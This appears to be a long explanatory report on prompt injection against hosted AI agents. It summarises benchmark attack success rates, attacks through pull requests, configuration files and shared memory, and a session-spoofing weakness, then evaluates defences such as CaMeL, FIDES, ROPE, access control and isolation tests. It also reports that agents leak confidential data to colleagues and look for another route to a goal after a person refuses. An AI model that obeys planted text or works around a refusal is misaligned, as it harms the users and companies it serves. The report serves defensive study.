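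The overall success rates ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 58% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but they combine two different situations. In 120 cases, the attacker planted text or files for the agent to find. In the other 60, the user asked the agent to run a script without knowing that the attacker had written or replaced it. The table separates the two, and its first column covers the simplest cases, in which the attacker only left instructions in a file, message or calendar entry.

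| Model | Planted instructions only (30 cases) | All planted content (120 cases) | Scripts the user asked for (60 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 28% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 43% | 88% |
| Average of all 12 models | 23% | 23% | 78% |

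Astra and Sonnet 5 never acted on planted content, but they ran most of the malicious scripts. Training a model to distrust text from strangers does little to protect it when its own user has vouched for the script. Opus 5 was much more careful with scripts, so models can avoid this weakness.

The zero success rates against Sonnet 5 and Astra are uncertain because neither model read the planted content in all 120 cases. Sonnet 5 read it in about 88 and Astra in only about 59, because Astra often finished its work without opening the relevant file. With so few exposures, the 95% confidence interval extends to a success rate of about 4% for Sonnet 5 and 6% for Astra. Both ranges include the roughly 3% that OpenAI measured for the GPT-5.6 models, so the benchmark can be used to distinguish good models from poor ones, but not from nearly perfect ones.

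The agents were worse at protecting information from colleagues than from outsiders. They often refused to send confidential material to an outside address, but put similar material in a shared folder or calendar event that an unauthorised colleague could open, apparently treating this as a normal part of the work.

A model could do its tasks well and still be vulnerable to attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score of the 12 models, 0.877 out of 1, but a third of all attacks on it succeeded. A user who checked only the finished valuation would not have noticed that the agent had also shared it.

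Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, so a determined colleague might succeed more often than these rates suggest. The planted-content cases otherwise favour the attacker. In half of them the attacker knows a few words of the user's request, and in the rest the attacker doesn't, but has a program that changes shared files while the agent works, which few colleagues would have.

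### Agents that review strangers' code

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in working GitHub repositories created for each run and then deleted. The agents reviewed outsiders' contributions automatically, without a maintainer approving the run. The study covers 11 attack scenarios and tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs of each attack.

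For nine models, the researchers compared planting instructions in the text of a pull request or issue with planting them in a configuration file, which coding agents read for a project's standing instructions. A stranger's pull request can include such a file, and the tested tools loaded it as if the project's owner had written it.

| Model | Attacks that worked through a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
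|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In total, 4 of 30 attacks worked through ordinary text and 14 of 18 through configuration files. The main reason for the difference is that the surrounding software presented configuration files as the owner's instructions, whereas most of these models had learned to treat pull requests as untrusted. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so the outcome also depends on the model. The paper covers only these models and the software of the time, and the vendors may have changed their tools since the researchers reported the problems.

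The platform can change the result even when the tool and the attack stay the same. An attempt to steal a credential through the text of a pull request failed in all five runs against Claude Code on GitHub and on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face's agent gave the pull request the same authority as the owner's configuration, but they did not inspect the agent.

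Simulated tests can miss such details. The researchers compared 69 attack routes on live GitHub repositories with the predictions of three widely used simulators. Fourteen of the routes worked. One simulator, AgentDojo, identified four of them and wrongly predicted success for eight routes that GitHub's restrictions blocked. The other two predicted that every route would fail. They were right more often than AgentDojo (80% against 74%) only because most of the routes failed. The simulators were not built to model GitHub's automation, so the result is weak evidence of their accuracy in an office setting such as APEX-Harm's.

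Five runs are also a small sample. The researchers calculate that an attack that fails in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

### From one exposure to twenty

A rate of 3% sounds low, but an agent may meet more than one planted text. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

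With p at 3% and n at 20, the formula gives 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. At Astra's average of 0.21%, 20 exposures give about 4%, and reaching 46% would take about 290. An exposure means reading one planted text, not one ordinary ticket, so using the formula also requires a guess about how often attacks occur.

Real exposures are not independent, so an average success rate of 3% could mean anything from a 3% to a 60% chance of at least one success in 20 exposures. The chance is 3% if Bob sends the same text 20 times and the model either always follows its instructions or never does, because the later copies add nothing to the first. It is 60% if no two exposures can both succeed, because the separate chances then add up. Independent exposures would give 46%.

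Published results suggest that repeated attempts are far from independent. In GitInject, all five runs of each attack on GitHub had the same outcome. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests that Anthropic published in February 2026. In one setting, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were easy to attack, while almost every attempt failed in others.

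This is reassuring for a single user, because an attack that has failed several times will probably keep failing, but less so for a platform, where many customers run the same model with similar settings. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to just one product, Anthropic's Claude Code Action.

Suppose 1,000 customers all receive the same planted text, which has a 3% chance of compromising each of them. The expected number of compromised customers is 30, whether or not their agents behave alike. If the agents fail independently, nearly every such text compromises roughly 30 customers. If they all behave identically, 97% of texts compromise nobody and the other 3% compromise all 1,000. Real platforms fall between these two cases because customers give their agents different instructions and tools.

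An attacker can also choose which text to send. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and then attack the real one. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including the cancellation of another customer's order. An average over all attempts would include its failures in the simulation, but the machine's owner would see only an attack that had already worked there. On a hosted platform, an attacker may be able to practise in their own account.

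### Has the risk fallen enough?

Developers report large improvements on almost every test they have repeated. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each successive model. One type of direct attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested whether the model was simply refusing more requests and found no loss of ordinary ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Safeguards around the model also help, as the drop from 31.5% to 0.5% for the Opus 4.8 browser agent shows.

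There is also some evidence from outside the laboratories. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant to try to extract a secret. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, concluded that the developers' training seems to make these attacks much harder.

Sceptics reply that a defence which works most of the time will fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In the formula above, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as n grows, for any p above zero. The Opus 4.6 results support them, since the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards on. GPT-Red also succeeded against models that had resisted human attackers, which suggests that a low measured rate may last only until a better attacker tries.

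The assistant in the email challenge also ran on Opus 4.6, so the same model resisted about 6,000 attempts in one setting but failed within 200 in most scenarios of another. In a third setting, a restricted coding environment, Anthropic's attacks never succeeded. The email assistant's owner had told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. That rule can work for a personal assistant, but Alice's support agent has to act on what customers write. The people sending emails may also have been less skilled than Anthropic's attackers, or have learned less from each failure.

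This evidence does not show that persistent attackers always succeed, which is the strong form of the sceptics' claim. Some targets may have a success rate of zero, or one so low that no attacker would bother, and we would expect the slow rise for Opus 4.6 if many targets were like this. But an operator cannot reliably tell which of its customers' agents are this resistant, because a test with no successes can only show that the rate is low. The sceptics are right about this narrower point, and it matters most when a single success would expose something valuable.

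Lower success rates still make attacks more laborious and easier to notice. If Bob has to file hundreds of strange tickets, somebody at Alice's company may well block him before one works. He avoids that risk if he can practise on a close copy of her agent, because his failures then appear only in his own account, where the platform operator might notice them but Alice cannot.

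## Which designs stop planted text from steering an agent, and at what cost?

A more resistant model makes each of Bob's attempts less likely to succeed. Several other defences surround the model with ordinary software that blocks a dangerous step every time, however Bob words his ticket. The main drawback is unfinished work, because software that cannot judge intent also blocks some honest requests.

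Two versions of Bob's ticket help compare these designs. In one, the planted text is a request for the figures in the discount file. In the other, it is a request to cancel another customer's order, which would do harm without disclosing anything.

### Retrieving only what every participant may read

The Microsoft researchers who invented Alice and Bob's email exchange published their strict version of the confidentiality rule in September 2025, under the name participant-aware access control. The service applies it when the agent fetches documents, before the agent writes anything. Instead of everything Alice may read, the service searches only

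{d : Alice ∈ readers(d) and Bob ∈ readers(d)}.

The discount file is not in this set, so it never enters the context window. Even if the model obeys Bob completely, it has no figures to give him, openly or in disguise. Alice can allow an exception when she reviews the draft, but an agent that sends replies without her review cannot use the file.

Bhatt and colleagues extend the principle to models that a company trains further on its own documents, since a model can reveal what it was trained on. Only people allowed to read every training document may use such a model. Almost nobody could use a model trained on all the company's files, so an administrator has to find a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Microsoft has built a version of this selection into Copilot Tuning, its service for training models on company data.

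The check restricts the agent less when the participants can all read more of the same material. Two colleagues on the same project may lose very little. For outside customers, the company would have to mark as readable any material its agent may quote to them, such as the shipping schedule. The permissions also have to be right. If somebody has left a salary file open to all staff, the check will let the agent use it in a reply to any colleague.

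Like any confidentiality rule, this one doesn't protect the other customer's order, because the agent can cancel the order without opening any document that Bob isn't allowed to see. To prevent the cancellation, the software has to account for Bob's influence on the decision.

### Fixing the plan before reading the ticket

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, addresses both versions of the ticket. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a short program. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' output in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees. When the program needs information from text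 in a variable, it passes the variable to a quarantined model that has no tools.

If Alice asks for replies to the morning's delivery questions, the program might have four steps:

1. Fetch the tickets.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the part number from each one.
3. Look up the shipping date.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply, and post it on the ticket.

Bob's text can influence what the quarantined model returns in steps 2 and 4, so he may get a wrong date or a strange reply. He cannot add a step that opens the discount file or cancels an order, because the planner finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched his ticket. If the program contains a choice, such as whether to send urgent tickets to a manager, his text can affect which branch runs, but the planner wrote both branches.

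A fixed plan is not enough if it needs private data. Suppose Alice wants each reply to quote the customer's own discount. The program now opens the file, and the quarantined model may see Bob's text beside everybody's figures. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Bob is not among the file's readers, so a policy based on readers would block any call to post a draft that drew on it. Alice's company could still quote discounts if it kept a separate record for each customer and let that customer read it.

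Bhatt and colleagues object that a disguised number can get past CaMeL's policies. This is a good argument against policies that inspect the wording of a reply, but a label stays on the draft whatever the draft says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a narrower gap. If whether a branch of the program runs depends on a secret, and the branch does not run, CaMeL may leave the result unlabelled. An observer could then learn a yes-or-no fact, but not a whole price list at once.

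CaMeL makes agents much less useful because its planner cannot see what tools return. The planner needs the format of every tool's output in advance, and it cannot change the plan in response to unexpected output. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shared among specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

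In a separate security test, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, so CaMeL could not improve its score. However, the test used fixed attacks, and a guarantee matters most against attackers who adapt.

The remaining 0.2% came from hand-offs between agents. One agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which treated the text as its own user's request. Each agent's guarantee held, but those guarantees did not extend to the system as a whole. This matters for hosted platforms where agents enlist each other, as in the ServiceNow ticket attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached. No attack then succeeded, but the change lowered scores on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less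 than one point for the two strongest models.

### Letting the agent look, then restricting it

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, lets the planner choose each step as it goes. It hides untrusted text in variables, but the planner may open one if it needs to. Once it does, its context counts as untrusted, and software limits what the planner can do. A consequential action, such as cancelling an order, requires a trusted context. The planner may send a message from an untrusted context only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in the message.

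The planner can also learn about the ticket more safely by having a quarantined model answer a question with only a few permitted answers, such as whether the ticket concerns a delivery. The planner then reads only the "yes" or "no". Bob can make that answer wrong, but he can hardly fit an instruction into it.

With FIDES, Alice's agent could read Bob's whole ticket and still answer his delivery question, if customers are allowed to read the shipping schedule. After reading the ticket, it could not cancel the other customer's order or send Bob the discounts.

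Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. The percentages below show the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last column counts successful attacks in a separate run, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
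| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The label checks stopped every attack, even on an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables stopped most attacks, but it mainly helped by recovering some of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Travel tasks were the exception, because many were allowed in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

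A better model cannot recover some of the lost work, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES is meant to refuse a payment that depends on an untrusted file. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, FIDES by design does not track secrets through every choice the agent makes, so it shares part of CaMeL's gap.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tables are unfair to the defence. A careful company would require a person to approve each payment an ordinary agent makes, so the fair comparison is how many tasks each agent finishes without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks that way, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, the paper's extension of FIDES, finished 59.1%.

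Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps the software would refuse. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once instead of approving each resulting action, so an email listing ten errands needs one approval instead of ten. Endorsing Bob's ticket would be a poor choice, because all of his text would become trusted, including anything Alice failed to notice.

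### Checking where each value came from

Of the 2026 successors, *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the best reported balance between preventing harmful actions and completing legitimate tasks. It checks the values the agent puts into sensitive tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than hiding text from the agent or holding it to a plan.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and some trusted account details, but no outside text. It decides where each sensitive value may come from: the request itself, an authenticated source that the user named, or the user's own protected records. The agent then runs freely until it proposes a call that would change something or send data out. At that point, ordinary software looks for each sensitive value in its permitted sources and blocks the call if any value is missing.

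On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7%, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The best of three similar defences the researchers singled out completed 18.3%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but attack success with ROPE stayed between 0.2 and 0.3% across the four models tested. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents another successor, ELBA, which completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies switched on. That comparison covered only AgentDojo's Slack tasks, so it does not show whether ELBA or ROPE is better.

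ROPE would block the cancellation if the order number appeared only in Bob's ticket and Alice had not named the ticket as a source. If she had told the agent to follow the instructions in Bob's ticket, ROPE might accept the number. The order system should therefore check that the order belongs to Bob.

The discount figures are harder for ROPE to protect. ROPE always allows read-only calls, so the agent can open the file, and the reply goes to Bob's own ticket, which is the right destination. A support desk would probably have to leave the reply's text unchecked, because newly written text will not appear word for word in any trusted source. ROPE would therefore work well with participant-aware access control, which would keep the figures away from the model while ROPE restricts the agent's actions.

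### Giving the agent less to misuse

Tracking text through an agent takes a purpose-built system. A company can also limit what a compromised agent can do. Suppose Alice's agent receives a credential that covers only the ticket queue and the shipping schedule and expires when the task ends. Bob may persuade the model to look for the discount file, but the file system will deny access. Similarly, a coding agent can use a credential that covers only the repository whose issue it is handling, which would have kept the private README out of GitLost.

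*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes several further limits. A platform can show an agent only the tools it needs, restrict the recipients and amounts it may enter, and remove sensitive fields from results before the model sees them. It can also stop an agent from passing on more authority than a subtask requires.

Deciding by hand which permissions each request needs would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested an automatic method on 600 requests invented for a fictional company. Compared with giving the agent all 15 available permissions, limiting permissions by the employee's department reduced severity-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

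In the tests, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, above the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use. The small model also grants too many permissions if an attacker can influence the task description. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, so they are likely to use any extra permissions they are granted.

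The service that receives a request can also check it. OAuth, the usual way of connecting an app to an account, grants permission for a type of operation, such as sending email. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which limits permission to the specific operations and values that the user's request implies. In tests with simulated services, PAuth accepted every legitimate task and rejected every adversarial call. Real requests are often vaguer, such as "Deal with the morning's tickets", which implies very little about which orders the agent may change.

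Platforms can keep credentials away from the model. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a vault that lets the agent choose a connection by name. Trusted software then adds the key, but only to requests to that connection's address. The vault passed all 16 of their checks, though they were testing their employer's product. A similar vault could have protected many of the keys that Guan took in "Comment and Control".

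The vault would not protect the discount file, because the agent can still use a key it cannot see. On the researchers' own risk scale, the vault lowered the score for credentials pasted into a chat from 25 to 4, but the score for overly broad permissions only from 20 to 15.

Splitting the work between two agents avoids Willison's dangerous combination. One agent reads tickets and has no access to private files, while the other can open private files but never reads a stranger's text directly. Bob's instructions can still reach the second agent in any free text that the ticket reader passes on. A safer hand-off contains only fixed fields that software can check, such as a part number and a type of request. Questions that don't fit the form would have to go to a person, which limits how much of the support desk's work the agents can take over.

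The last measure in this group is to limit outbound channels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives cloud platforms the job of providing isolated environments with restricted file and network access. A support agent rarely needs to load outside images or contact unknown websites, so Alice would lose very little if both were blocked, and blocking them would close the route used in many published leaks. Bob could still read the reply on his ticket, so data could still leak that way.

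### Dividing shared state

When several customers or colleagues share an agent service, the platform has to control what each person's requests can retrieve and what the agent may store. A search that ranks documents only by relevance will return another customer's document if it is the best match.

In May 2026, Arceo and Narsing published a layered architecture for this problem in *Securing the Agent*. The system labels each document with its owner's details when the document is added. At search time, the service checks those details against the identity of the person asking and passes only permitted text to the model. Customers can share one model because it never receives one customer's documents while answering another. All searching and tool calling runs on the server, since a modified program on a customer's computer could skip the checks.

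The researchers tested the design with 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants. Without the checks, 98 to 100% of attempts to find another tenant's material succeeded, compared with none when the checks were on. None of 90 attempts using injected instructions succeeded either, because the search service applies the same rule to every request from the model. The checks added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

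Some databases filter out forbidden documents only after searching, which can make them much less useful. They find the best matches among everybody's documents, then discard those the user isn't allowed to see, which may leave nothing. In one test of such a database, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five results fell from 100% with 100 stored passages to 0.2% with 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

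The design should produce a leakage rate of zero if the software has no bugs, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation works. The test also assumes that the platform correctly identifies the requester, an assumption that failed in BodySnatcher. The result applies only to leaks between tenants. Bob's ticket and the discount file both belong to Alice's company, and Alice may read both, so the filter would let her agent retrieve them together. Adding Bob to the check, as Bhatt and colleagues propose, would close that gap with much the same mechanism.

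Memory needs a similar division. *OGX* (2026) reports that the open-source server implementing this architecture keeps each tenant's conversation history separate. A shared agent in a company's Slack channel would need a finer division, by user or by task, to stop Bob's standing instructions from reaching Alice. But dividing memory by task can cut an agent off from information it needs, as the cross-user poisoning tests showed.

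Platforms can also check notes before storing them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it. It calls validation before storage "the missing gate". During this check, a platform could attach an expiry date and a provenance label, so that a rule Bob sets for reminders would apply only to his own. Screening new messages does not help once a harmful note is in memory. Removing the note later is difficult because the agent may already have copied it into summaries or acted on it, and few systems can undo those effects.

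### Content filters

A content filter removes or flags text that looks like an injection before the agent reads it. Filters are popular partly because companies can add them without redesigning the agent. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that filters struggle to tell malicious text from legitimate information, so they either miss attacks or remove material that the task requires.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on their resistance to revised attacks and their effect on ordinary tasks. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% succeeded once the attacker could revise them. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. CaMeL and ROPE held up against revised attacks, as expected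 from their designs, though CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points, but one of ROPE's designers led the comparison.

How precisely the user phrased the request also mattered. With PIGuard in place, revised attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified the action and its details, and 54% when the user had left the choice of action to the outside text. Alice's instruction to deal with the morning's tickets leaves that choice to the tickets. If she asked only for replies to delivery questions, she would make the agent safer with almost no drawback.

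A filter is still useful as an extra layer. It catches known attacks with little overhead, and the operator may learn from its alerts that Bob keeps trying.

### Human approval

Human approval can stop an attack that every other defence has missed. If Alice were answering a question about a delivery, she would probably notice a request to cancel a stranger's order. But people approve many requests without looking closely.

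*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

This is partly because people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The paper also cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code automatically approve actions more often but interrupt the agent more often too. Some of them may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each step. That is a reasonable way to manage an assistant, but they may intervene too late to stop a single harmful message.

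*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns platforms not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. It also points out that agents usually look for another way to reach their goal after a person refuses a request. So if Alice declines one suspicious action, her agent may try to achieve Bob's goal another way.

Platforms can interrupt users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that request approval for a whole plan. A plan approved before the agent reads Bob's ticket protects Alice only if software then prevents the agent from deviating from it. Permanently approving a type of action also saves time, but it gradually expands what a compromised agent can do unnoticed.

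Label tracking reduces approval requests without giving such blanket permission. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 because it requested approval only for actions that the policies did not already allow.

Better information would help Alice judge the remaining approval requests. When she sees only a polite draft and a button, she cannot tell that Bob's ticket contained hidden text or that the agent opened the discount file. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels in the approval prompt. Alice could then see that a customer wrote the ticket and that the draft draws on a file he is not allowed to read, which would give her a reason to refuse even if the draft looked harmless.

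## What isolation guarantees should a hosted agent platform offer?

Alice's company can't inspect the machines that run her agent, so it has to rely on the provider's promises. A promise of "enterprise-grade security" is too vague to check, but a customer with two accounts can easily test a promise that Bob's agent can't open a file that Alice's agent saved.

The eight guarantees below are specific enough to test, and each addresses a failure in a real product or an experiment. Alice and Bob may be colleagues or work for different companies. A "marker" is a unique, harmless piece of text, such as an invented project name, used to trace where information has travelled.

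| Guarantee | Failure behind it | Test with two accounts | Can code enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: one user's run cannot read or change another's files, memory or processes | Rogue Agent, where a customer's chatbots shared one environment | Bob's agent saves a marker to disk. Alice's agent searches for it during his session and afterwards | Yes |
| Credentials: a key works only for the right person and task, and the model never sees it | "Comment and Control", where agents posted their projects' keys | Alice connects a service with a dummy key. Bob tries to start a session that uses her connection, and both search their sandboxes for the key | Yes |
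| Memory: what Bob tells an agent stays out of Alice's runs unless someone with authority shares it | Cross-user poisoning of shared agents | Bob asks the agent to remember a marker. Alice asks about it in another conversation | Yes, with separate memories. Within a shared memory, it can only be made likely |
| Retrieval: a search returns only what the person asking may read | Asana's server, which could show one customer's data to another | Alice saves a marker in a private file. Bob searches for its exact words | Yes, if the permissions are right |
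| Audience: nobody receives output that draws on something they may not read, unless a person approves | GitLost | Alice asks her agent to copy a marker from a private file into a reply to Bob | Yes, but it also blocks some honest replies |
| Provenance: the platform records who wrote what the agent reads, and limits its actions accordingly | The Cline incident, where a stranger's issue title could steer an agent that ran commands | Bob's ticket openly asks for a harmless action reserved for staff, such as adding a label. Alice tells her agent to do what the ticket asks | Code can keep the record and block the action, but it cannot stop the text from influencing the model |
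| Logging: the customer can trace each run from request to output | Rogue Agent, where customers' logs omitted the crucial change | A colleague reconstructs the other tests from the logs alone | Yes, for the events the provider chooses to record |
| Notice: the provider promptly tells affected customers what others could see | Asana, which took twelve days | The provider stages a leak between two test accounts and times its notice to each | No, because people have to investigate and decide |

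None of these tests involves an attack. In the audience test, for example, Alice requests the forbidden reply herself. If software blocks the reply, it should also block the same reply when Bob's planted text prompts it. If the model declines instead, the platform has enforced nothing, and the model may comply next time. A test with planted text would be less informative, because a model that resists such text could pass on a platform with no controls.

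Passing a test is still limited evidence, because testers can only try the routes they know about. Azure Container Instances would probably have passed a direct test of its virtual machines, even though an attacker could have used the Azurescape token to get around them. When the result depends on the model, as it does when users share a memory, one pass means little, so testers have to repeat the test many times.

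### Who owns a session?

Most of the guarantees assume that the platform can identify the user making each request. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running customers' agents, isolates sessions well but leaves identifying the user to another party.

In AgentCore's standard form, each user session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. AWS promises in *Use isolated sessions for agents* to destroy the microVM and clear its memory when the session ends. This execution guarantee is clear, and customers can test much of it.

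However, AWS does not track which user each session belongs to. The customer's software sends a session ID with every request, and AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that AgentCore checks the ID's format but not whether it belongs to the caller. Suppose a shop builds a support agent on AgentCore, and the shop's server calls AWS under one identity for all its shoppers. If the server accepts session IDs from shoppers' browsers, Bob can send Alice's ID and his request will go to her session. The microVM does not prevent this, because AWS receives a valid request from the shop.

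AWS tells customers to work out the session ID on their own server from the user's login. For high-security services, it recommends a separate AWS identity for each user or tenant, so that its permission system can limit which agents each one may call.

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes a similar choice for agents that connect to users' outside accounts. The shop can identify the user with a plain text field, which AWS does not verify, or with a signed token, whose issuer, signature and expiry AWS checks. AWS recommends the token for production. The plain field has much the same weakness as the email address in BodySnatcher if the shop fills it with whatever the shopper's browser sends.

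Anthropic's Managed Agents service also leaves the customer to match each user with the right credentials. A "vault" holds one end user's credentials, and the customer's software specifies a vault when it starts a session. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for the same workspace can use any vault in it. If the shop's server attached Alice's vault to Bob's session by mistake, his agent could act in her Slack account.

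The providers have a reasonable excuse, because only the shop knows which shopper has signed in. But they could require a signed token naming the user before opening a session, then check that the session and vault belong to that user. Developers would have slightly more to set up, but a careless mistake in the shop's server code would be much less dangerous.

### Keys and networks

Several providers now keep keys away from the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent with no secrets. It runs in one container, while separate trusted containers hold the keys for the model and for GitHub and add them to its requests. Anthropic's Claude Tag, released for Slack in June 2026 and still in public beta, has a similar design. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the agent's requests leave its sandbox through a proxy, which adds a key only if the destination matches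 a rule an administrator has set.

AgentCore offers a service that stores keys for outside accounts, but any code in a microVM can obtain the credentials of the AWS role under which the agent runs. The customer therefore has to limit that role's permissions. A busy team may find this hard, because AWS's own command-line tool generates policies with broad access that AWS warns customers not to use in production.

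Network access varies even between products from the same company. Claude Tag only allows access to websites permitted by a rule, though the rules in a new setup already permit a list of software registries and developer sites. *Inside Claude Tag*, by the security company Pluto Security, describes a test with the company's own website in which the proxy blocked the request and the customer's log recorded the user, channel and thread behind it. Managed Agents gives agents unrestricted internet access by default, according to Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents*. This may be convenient for developers, but it leaves open the outbound channel that many published attacks have used.

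### What agents remember and repeat

Pluto Security also ran a test very similar to the memory test in the table. One user asked Claude Tag to save a harmless fact in a public Slack channel. Another user who had never joined that channel asked about the fact in a different public channel and received it word for word, with a link to the original message. Facts saved in a private channel did not appear in public ones.

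The main danger of shared memory is that Bob can save a false fact that Claude later repeats to Alice as established knowledge. In Pluto Security's test, Claude brought up the planted fact when answering a later question that didn't mention it. Confidentiality is a smaller concern, because most members of a Slack workspace can read its public channels anyway. Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* confirms that any channel member can write to the channel's memory. OpenAI's Slack agents share memory less widely, because each channel has its own.

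Managed Agents starts each session with no memory unless the developer attaches a store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of one store that the whole organisation can read but agents cannot change, and a writable store for each user. That arrangement would keep Bob's reminder rule away from Alice while still giving her access to the company handbook. AWS's guidance lists sharing memory by default as a common mistake and recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group. The customer has to choose which division suits its work.

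GitHub has extensive controls on an agent's output, but they don't check who will be able to read it. The agent cannot write to GitHub directly. Its proposed comments and code changes wait until it has finished, and then software checks their type and number, removes unapproved links and looks for secrets. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a second AI agent also reviews the proposals and can stop the whole batch. A README file posted in a public comment could pass these checks, because it contains no key and commenting is an approved action.

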